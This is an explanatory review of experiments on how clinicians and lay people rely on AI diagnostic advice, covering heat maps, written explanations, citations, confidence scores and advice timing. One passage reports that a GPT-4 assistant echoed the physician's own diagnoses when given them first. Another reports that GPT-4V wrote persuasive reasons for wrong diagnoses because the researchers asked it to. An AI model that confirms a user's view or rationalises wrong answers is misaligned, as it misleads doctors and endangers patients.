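In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group. One possible reason they overrated the drug for the highly sensitive group is that, by following the AI, they left only about three of those 30 patients untreated, so they had almost no comparison that could show the AI was wrong.

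The drug in the second experiment did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 37% of those it labelled less sensitive. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was now zero. They gave these ratings after leaving an average of 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated and seeing most of them recover. People often credit useless treatments in this way without any AI, and the experiment had no group without AI labels, so only the gap between the two ratings can be evidence that the classification misled physicians.

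The physicians had some reason to defer to the AI, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference to an unfamiliar system. But physicians who were deferring sensibly should have deferred less as they saw 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted the labels. On a real ward, outcomes arrive later and patients differ in many other ways, so a faulty classification would be harder to detect from outcomes alone.

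### Heat maps that showed the fault

An explanation could let doctors see the basis for the AI's output before the patient's outcome is known, which those physicians could not do. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they estimated how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways).

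Every clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, to set a baseline, and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six sets of predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bone, which loses density with age, instead of the lungs. This is about as clear a warning as a heat map can give, because doctors don't look for pneumonia in bone.

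Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each model.

| Predictions from | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps did not make the bad predictions noticeably more persuasive, but most of the drop in performance caused by the biased models remained.

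Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is a little stronger than their figures support. Clinicians who noticed the fault and ignored the model would have returned to baseline, a recovery of 11.3 points. The interval excludes a recovery that large but not one of seven points, which would be more than half of the harm. So heat maps that pointed at the wrong part of the body did not fully protect clinicians, and they may have protected them partly or not at all.

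### Written reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A written explanation can give medically sensible reasons for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one, whereas a heat map that highlights the collarbones at least looks odd. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds among 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Clinicians in the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

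The lay participants each judged whether the skin lesions in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The classifier was right on ten and wrong on two. All participants saw its diagnosis and confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw either a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation.

A different AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, even when it was wrong. In one case, the classifier had labelled an abnormal but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V cited a standard sign of melanoma: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Explanations written this way could hardly help anyone notice that the classifier was wrong.

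| Shown to lay people with the diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation was associated with larger gains from right advice and larger losses from wrong advice, and written explanations had the largest of both. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the loss from wrong advice was 6.2 points larger with a written explanation than with the bare diagnosis. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.108), as could the extra gain from right advice. But the gap between results with right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations (p = 0.032), so participants' results depended more on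 whether the AI was right.

Written explanations did best overall because the AI was right on five images out of six. Compared with a bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points on images the AI got right and subtracted 6.5 points on images it got wrong. With the same effects, written explanations would do worse than a bare diagnosis if the AI were right on fewer than about 58% of images. The harm may also occur in the clinic. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's wrong verdict, so the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find the right diagnosis.

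People with some medical training still have this problem. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose the right drug for patients in 15 written cases. The students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could then change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw the model's reasoning.

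The reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, and both effects were statistically significant. Because GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases, accuracy rose overall by 3.3 points. By the same calculation as before, the reasoning would lower overall accuracy if the model were right less than about 44% of the time. Students who saw the reasoning also became more certain of their answers when the model was wrong. Wrong advice with reasoning lowered accuracy most, by 12.4 points, among able students who had been suitably unsure of their own answers, so knowledge gave surprisingly little protection.

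### Did the physicians catch the errors?

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study seem to contradict this pattern, since wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. In the university's news report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says that clinicians "caught AI errors". Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests in the report that clinicians form their own view first, and use their medical knowledge to test the AI's answer.

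However, the physicians had a much harder task than the lay people. They had to name the disease from a photograph, with no list of options and no patient history. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice reduces accuracy only when it replaces a right answer, so it could have lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

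The experiment produced too few physician diagnoses that wrong advice could change to compare one explanation with another. Only about half of the physicians, around 76 people, gave a first diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. Each met an average of 2.5 cases with wrong advice, or roughly 190 in total. If their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of those cases, the AI could have overturned about 22 right answers, spread over four kinds of display. With written explanations, the lay people's accuracy fell 21.1 points from about 70%, a loss of close to a third of their right answers. The same proportional loss among the physicians would have been about seven diagnoses.

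The accuracy figures also leave out some cases in which physicians followed wrong advice. If a physician first diagnosed a skin lymphoma as psoriasis, then switched to the AI's wrong suggestion of atopic dermatitis, the physician's score stayed at zero. To show that physicians caught the AI's errors, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnosis, whatever they had written before.

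Xu and colleagues offer the medical students as a check on the difficulty of the task, since the students diagnosed the same kind of cases and deferred to the AI more often. But the study classed participants as deferential if they got none of the cases right where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would meet that definition about three times in four, and a less skilled student would meet it more often. After adjustment, the groups differed by 6.7 percentage points, which could reflect the physicians' greater skill as easily as greater caution.

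Physicians gained less from written explanations than from the other displays. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone. This difference could be due to chance, though it could also suggest that they distrusted the text. The paper's main text gives p = 0.268 for this comparison and its supplement gives p = 0.205, which fits the reported confidence interval better.

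Physicians' confidence provides better evidence of critical reading. Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.49 among physicians with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, and written explanations kept an advantage over the other displays when the AI was wrong. This suggests that the text helped physicians judge how far to trust their own answers, but the groups were small, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians resist wrong advice better than lay people do.

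The study also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some answered before seeing it, while others saw it from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, among lay people and physicians alike. The share of deferential lay people was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians, 19 points, came with written explanations. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. That may be good practice, but this evidence depends on the same doubtful measure of deference.

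### Citations as a check

Doctors can't easily check a model's stated reasons, but they can read the sources it cites. The group behind the melanoma experiments built CORA, a dermatology assistant that answers questions by searching guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA on 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

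Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and CORA right (RAIR), and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and CORA wrong (RSR). So they distinguished between good and bad advice. But both rates were very different when physicians thought that a citation supported the answer.

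| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians nearly always kept their own right answer when they found no support for the AI's wrong one. They gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought they had found support. Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians can rely on a citation instead of scrutinizing the answer, even though the citation is meant to encourage scrutiny.

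In the same counts, though, physicians found a supportive citation in 71% of the disagreements where CORA was right and only 48% of those where it was wrong. Reading the passages therefore gave them reason to doubt roughly half of the wrong advice that could have misled them. They were also right to take support seriously, because CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most raters found a supportive citation and 65.8% when they did not. But when physicians found a supportive citation for a wrong answer, they followed CORA almost as readily as when it was right.

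The comparison is observational because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians decided which citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Supportive-looking passages may also have been more common on questions where the wrong answer was already plausible. Either effect would produce the pattern in the table even if the citations had no influence.

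Every physician in the study saw citations, so it can't show whether physicians would have kept more of their right answers without citations. Advice from a language model can mislead doctors even when it has no citations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, gave some physicians ChatGPT-4o recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six vignettes. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Chanda and colleagues note that the flawed advice lowered accuracy despite this training.

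### How many wrong answers a trial needs

Researchers could test whether an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong advice by randomly assigning them to receive advice with or without an explanation, then comparing the two groups' RSR. But very few decisions would count, because RSR includes only those where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose clinicians keep 65% of their right answers against wrong advice, as they did with CORA, and an explanation raises this to 75%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and count a result as significant if p is below 0.05 in a two-sided test. The number of eligible decisions they need in each group is then:

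*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 326

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

In the CORA study, 48 of the 736 decisions (6.5%) were eligible. At that rate, a trial would need about 5,000 decisions in each group to collect 326 eligible ones. If each physician answered 16 questions, the trial would need about 625 physicians in total, compared with 46 in CORA.

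The 6.5% is the share of all decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%) and that physicians were initially right in 48 of those 92 (52%). A more accurate AI would require a larger trial, because such cases would be rarer. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of decisions, each group would need about 12,500 decisions.

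These numbers also hold only if decisions are independent, but a stubborn doctor may reject all advice, right or wrong. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of eligible decisions per doctor and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten eligible decisions per doctor and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 326 decisions become about 620. The CORA study had only one eligible decision per doctor on average, which makes this correction negligible. But several doctors may see the same wrong answer, and their reactions to it will also be correlated.

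Most experiments in this field are far smaller. A trial with as many decisions as CORA (736), half with explanations and half without, would have about 24 eligible decisions in each group. If explanations raised RSR from 65% to 75%, the trial would detect the increase about one time in eight. Otherwise it would find no significant difference, and readers might conclude that explanations don't help. A significant result would overstate the effect, because the observed difference would have to be at least about 26 points, more than twice the true difference.

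This makes the null results among clinicians look weaker. Jabbour and colleagues ran one of the largest trials, but the width of their confidence interval implies 80% power only for a benefit of about seven percentage points, nearly two-thirds of the harm that the biased models did. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the chain-of-thought group followed wrong advice about as often as the group shown diagnoses alone. But the chain-of-thought group saw fewer than 100 wrong diagnoses, so this comparison has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points either way. The 19 intensive-care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* each assessed six simulated patients, so the study had at most 114 prescriptions across safe and unsafe advice. Khanna and colleagues, who did find a significant effect, had about 1,000 decisions in which the AI was wrong.

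Jabbour and colleagues' small trial found no statistically significant effect of heat maps, but its confidence interval includes both a small harm and a useful benefit. A manufacturer therefore could not cite the trial to show that heat maps are harmless when a model fails.

Researchers can run a trial with fewer physicians and decisions if they add AI errors. If CORA had been wrong half the time, and physicians had still been right on 52% of the questions it got wrong, a trial would need about 1,250 decisions in each group, or 78 physicians answering 16 questions each. Jabbour and colleagues did something similar by using a biased model for half of the AI-assisted cases. But clinicians who often get bad advice may grow more suspicious than they would with software that is wrong one time in eight, so such a trial could overstate how well they would catch errors in practice.

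## Why do explanations raise trust in wrong advice, and what reduces it?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent, they may find the explanation too much work to check, or its fluent prose may make them surer than they should be. Each cause suggests a different remedy. Making the AI's advice quicker to check could help doctors who are too busy to check it, but it would do little for doctors who see no need to check.

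### Explanations as a sign of competence

A doctor who can't tell whether a diagnosis is right may still notice that the software gave reasons for it and conclude that somebody built the tool with care. If explanations raise trust this way, the presence of an explanation should affect trust more than its content does.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports on 6,400 decisions that participants made with an AI's predictions on census or student data. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw a written explanation whose tone ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the most insistent version seemed to reduce it, perhaps because it put people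 off.

That experiment varied the tone of the explanations, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed bad reasons. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning behind them was faulty as when it was sound, which fits the idea that an explanation's content matters little.

Explanations tend to raise clinicians' trust. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence, 24 of which reported an increase. But when Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals for *Towards HCXAI*, the respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust. Both findings can be true, since people are often swayed by things they consider unimportant.

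*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, although they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. If clinicians treated an explanation only as a sign that the system was competent, explanations would raise trust in every system equally, so clinicians must sometimes learn something from the content.

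*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants in which stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Accuracy figures from testing might help if people use explanations as a stand-in for proof of competence, but a doctor who learns that the software is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about a particular patient.

### The cost of checking

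Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain from it. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an essay on the design of AI advice, describes their five studies, in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. How much people overrelied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations in earlier experiments may have failed to reduce overreliance because they did not make the AI's answer easier to check.

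On this account, an explanation could either help or harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor believes the software is wrong for one patient in ten and that a two-minute check would reveal half of its errors. The doctor would expect to spend 40 minutes checking 20 patients to catch one error. An explanation that shortens each check to one minute reduces the total to 20 minutes. If the check still takes two minutes but the explanation convinces the doctor that the software is wrong for only one patient in 20, the total rises to 80 minutes. An explanation that does both leaves the total at 40 minutes, so the doctor has no more reason to check than before.

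In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can read either an explanation or the evidence itself. They asked 208 crowdworkers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. All participants saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the AI had used to reach the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, while others saw why the AI was certain or uncertain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

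Participants rated the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. Yet they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and returned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People can therefore read an explanation instead of checking the evidence, because a summary is quicker to read. This is harmless if they can tell when the summary is bad. But if the documents don't support the AI's verdict and the summary is well written, people would have no reason to open them.

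*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appears to analyse the same experiment, found that people who used the evidence tended to trust the AI less, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). Distrust may have led people to check the evidence, or checking it may have led them to distrust the AI.

The amount of checking also depended on the task. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Several participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction and allowed five minutes per claim. They also put the documents inside the display, because people in an earlier experiment had opened at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time. Work on a ward is more like the timed task, and few clinical tools let users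 reach the evidence in one click.

Easy access to evidence does not help when the evidence seems to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues showed physicians the cited passages and told them to judge each one, but the physicians still gave up most of their right answers when they thought a passage supported the AI's wrong answer.

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should also check more when more depends on the answer. The maze studies found an effect of money, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that higher stakes did little to protect people from advice that was often wrong. Participants could answer questions or say that they did not know. Access to the AI advice made them less likely to admit ignorance, and higher stakes did not significantly change this (p = 0.312). The advice raised participants' confidence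 by 46 points with low stakes and 36 with high stakes, but it lowered their accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, about 18 and 16 percentage points. They may have had nothing to check the advice against, though they could have said "I don't know" without checking.

In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This is a sensible way to save time if the AI's confident predictions are usually right, but it can lead people to miss the ones that are wrong. The same participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was, which can lead people to reject good advice.

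### More agreement with right and wrong advice alike

An explanation normally gives reasons for the AI's answer, so a wrong diagnosis comes with supporting reasons just as a right one does. A reader who gives some weight to every argument will therefore agree more often with both, even if they consider the explanation carefully.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows this pattern in a study of 240 people in Germany and Austria, who judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. They received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right for 12 of the cars. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

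| Shown with the overall verdict | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Written explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The fullest display raised correct decisions by 5.1 percentage points. But participants with that display followed right advice only 13 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 12 points for those who saw only the verdict. They followed the AI more often overall but were barely better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI had been right on only 30% of the cars, and people had followed it at the same rates, the group with the fullest display would have decided correctly 48% of the time and the group with only the verdict 51%.

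When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, but when the verdicts conflicted, their decisions didn't change. Participants therefore didn't use the separate verdicts to notice doubtful cases, such as a car that looks fairly priced in photographs but expensive on paper. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, though participants had no way of knowing that. Outside the experiment, two sources that agree often deserve more trust. They deserve less when the same model produced both, as it did here, because the model may make the same mistake twice.

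The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, then explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability instead of making a separate case for each verdict. The experiment did not test these ideas. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a more direct remedy for one-sided explanations by also giving arguments against the AI's answer. They studied lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, both with a simulated AI assistant. People who trusted the assistant more at the start of an interaction were more likely to rely on it. The researchers therefore gave supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause before responding also reduced overreliance.

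A hospital could easily adopt the pauses, though they would add some waiting. Adjusting explanations to a doctor's trust would be harder, because the software would need a current estimate of that trust. The software would also show doctors with different levels of trust different arguments about the same scan, which some might find manipulative if they learned of it.

Similar past cases may be a less one-sided kind of explanation, since people can compare them with the new case and draw their own conclusions, but they don't always reduce overreliance. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature scores led to overreliance while similar examples reduced it, and people with examples outperformed both the AI and people working alone. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, however, lay people lost slightly more accuracy to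 wrong advice when they saw similar images. Those images all had the same diagnosis the AI had given, so they only added support for its answer.

### Fluent prose and confidence

A language model writes equally polished reasons for right and wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, examined how such reasons affect people's accuracy and confidence. An earlier version was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its abstract, according to SmarterArticles, claimed that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI." The August 2026 revision dropped that claim and concluded that no single kind of support works best for every task.

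The evidence about confidence comes from 27 master's students who solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 with the answer and then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation therefore made the students slightly more confident but no more accurate. No student answered a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle for longer.

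The figures that attracted attention come from a second experiment on the same kind of puzzle, with 100 students in five groups. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles for each group, six that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. A third experiment used the same design with 80 students and verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers counted an error as recovered if the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

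| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | AI errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
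| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as those who read explanations. With 20 students per group and four wrong answers per student, the percentages amount to 30 recoveries out of 80 for probabilities and 13 out of 80 for explanations. The revised paper reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four AI displays (p = 0.055), but the sample is so small that a large difference remains possible.

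Even a significant result would be hard to interpret. SmarterArticles describes the 16.2% as how often people "caught a machine's mistake", but a student who saw that the AI was wrong and then chose another wrong panel did not count as having recovered. Students without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so the difficulty of the puzzles probably explains many of the failures to recover. Unlike the explanations, the probabilities covered all the answer options, so a student who doubted the AI's first choice could pick the runner-up. The explanations also came with answers from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with answers from a specialised neural network, so the two groups did not see the same wrong answers.

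On the LSAT questions, AI-written explanations helped students both to accept right advice and to correct wrong advice. Accuracy was 72.5% with these explanations and 48.5% with the answer alone, a statistically significant gain. Only the group given these explanations beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, so one of the two is probably a copying error, and it is uncertain whether the recovery result is significant. Still, the results look much more like better judgement than blanket agreement, so the earlier claim of a general paradox does not hold.

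The results may differ because explanations of visual puzzles are harder to check than explanations of arguments. If an explanation claims that an argument confuses correlation with cause, a student can check by rereading the argument. If it describes a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason, but their two experiments can't isolate the cause because they also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities.

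Written reasons for a diagnosis from an image may resemble the visual puzzles more than the LSAT questions. A reader can compare a sentence about an asymmetrical mole with the photograph in a second, but needs training to know how much the asymmetry matters, so the explanation makes the diagnosis easier to check only for readers with that training. In the dermatology experiment, the lay people who read such sentences lost more accuracy to wrong advice than anyone else.

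A confidence score can replace a written explanation, but it has to be well calibrated, which means that answers with 70% confidence, for example, are right about 70% of the time. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles with AI advice and found that well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20%. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw those probabilities did no better than students who saw the answer alone. A hospital can check calibration on its own past cases, which is much easier than checking whether thousands of written explanations are sound.

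Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have raised accuracy on the visual puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. They applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so nobody has yet seen how people would behave under it. In medicine, it would also prevent doctors from correcting the AI when it is confidently wrong.

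### Judging before seeing the advice

If people accept explanations because thinking takes effort, software can make them think first. The simplest way is to ask for their own answer before showing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs of this kind, known as cognitive forcing. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), the designs reduced overreliance but made the system less pleasant to use.

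Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared showing physicians an AI's advice before and after they made their own diagnosis. The 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a colleague. One group diagnosed each case first and then entered its answer into the system. The other group saw the AI's analysis first. For both groups, the system then listed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

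Physicians who judged the case before seeing the AI's output scored 82% overall, and those who saw the output first scored 85%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's output first did 8.9% better (p = 0.026). Like the overall scores, final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study was about the same in either order.

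This result is disappointing for judging first, but it barely tests whether the remedy reduces trust in wrong advice. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians saw little wrong advice, and following the AI more closely would have raised their scores. Judging first did not prevent all harm from the AI. After these physicians saw its analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases).

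Judging first also took longer, though how much longer is uncertain. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the average for judging first rose to 723 seconds, a statistically significant 92 seconds more than with the AI first. With that difference, an outpatient doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend about half an hour more on them.

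The trial also found that the AI tended to repeat the physician's answer when it received that answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when the physician went first, and in 3% when the AI went first. Having the physician go first protected the physician from the AI's influence but unintentionally let the physician influence the AI. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could then receive a well-written confirmation of it and have even less reason to doubt it. The fix is simple in principle, because the system could complete and store its own analysis before it receives the physician's.

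Asking physicians for a first answer does nothing for those who have no firm answer. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage puzzle experiment, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when their confidence was lowest, and in 35.9% when it was highest. People who are confident and wrong would also resist good advice, so committing to a first answer helps most when a doctor's confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

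### Leaving the reasoning to the doctor

A less prescriptive form of advice might also keep doctors thinking. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians. The AI system had appeared to improve on doctors' decisions across the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, but its advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The experiment used six of these complex cases as vignettes, because the AI's advice in them was often poor. Five sepsis experts rated every possible combination of fluids and vasopressors in advance.

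Each physician received one of three kinds of advice: a recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. They also treated one randomly chosen case without AI.

| Advice | Decisions that were optimal | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
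| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made the best decisions when they were shown a recommended treatment, the most prescriptive kind of advice. They did significantly better than physicians who were shown options to avoid (p = 0.002), but no kind of advice differed significantly from working without AI. The recommended treatment was a poor choice more than half the time, and physicians who saw it made good decisions far more often than if they had always followed it.

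Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. This increase did not differ significantly between good and bad recommendations. When the recommendation was poor, physicians also tended to choose a plan one step away from it, with slightly more or less fluid or vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues interpret this as physicians adapting weak advice into something better, perhaps because the advice made them reconsider the patient. One participant reported spending more time on the case because "I felt like someone else was watching over me".

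Physicians could produce part of the same pattern simply by moving partway from their own plan towards the AI's. They would then choose a plan close to the AI's when the AI's is poor and far from their own, and the AI's plan itself when it is good and already close to theirs. This compromise would protect patients in either case without requiring physicians to know which recommendations were poor.

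The advice on what to avoid did not prevent overreliance either. When the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI. Many said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid. Some physicians who received several options found them confusing, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also did worst with a list of candidate diagnoses. Several options give a doctor more to interpret, and studying the software's reasoning leaves less time for the patient's case.

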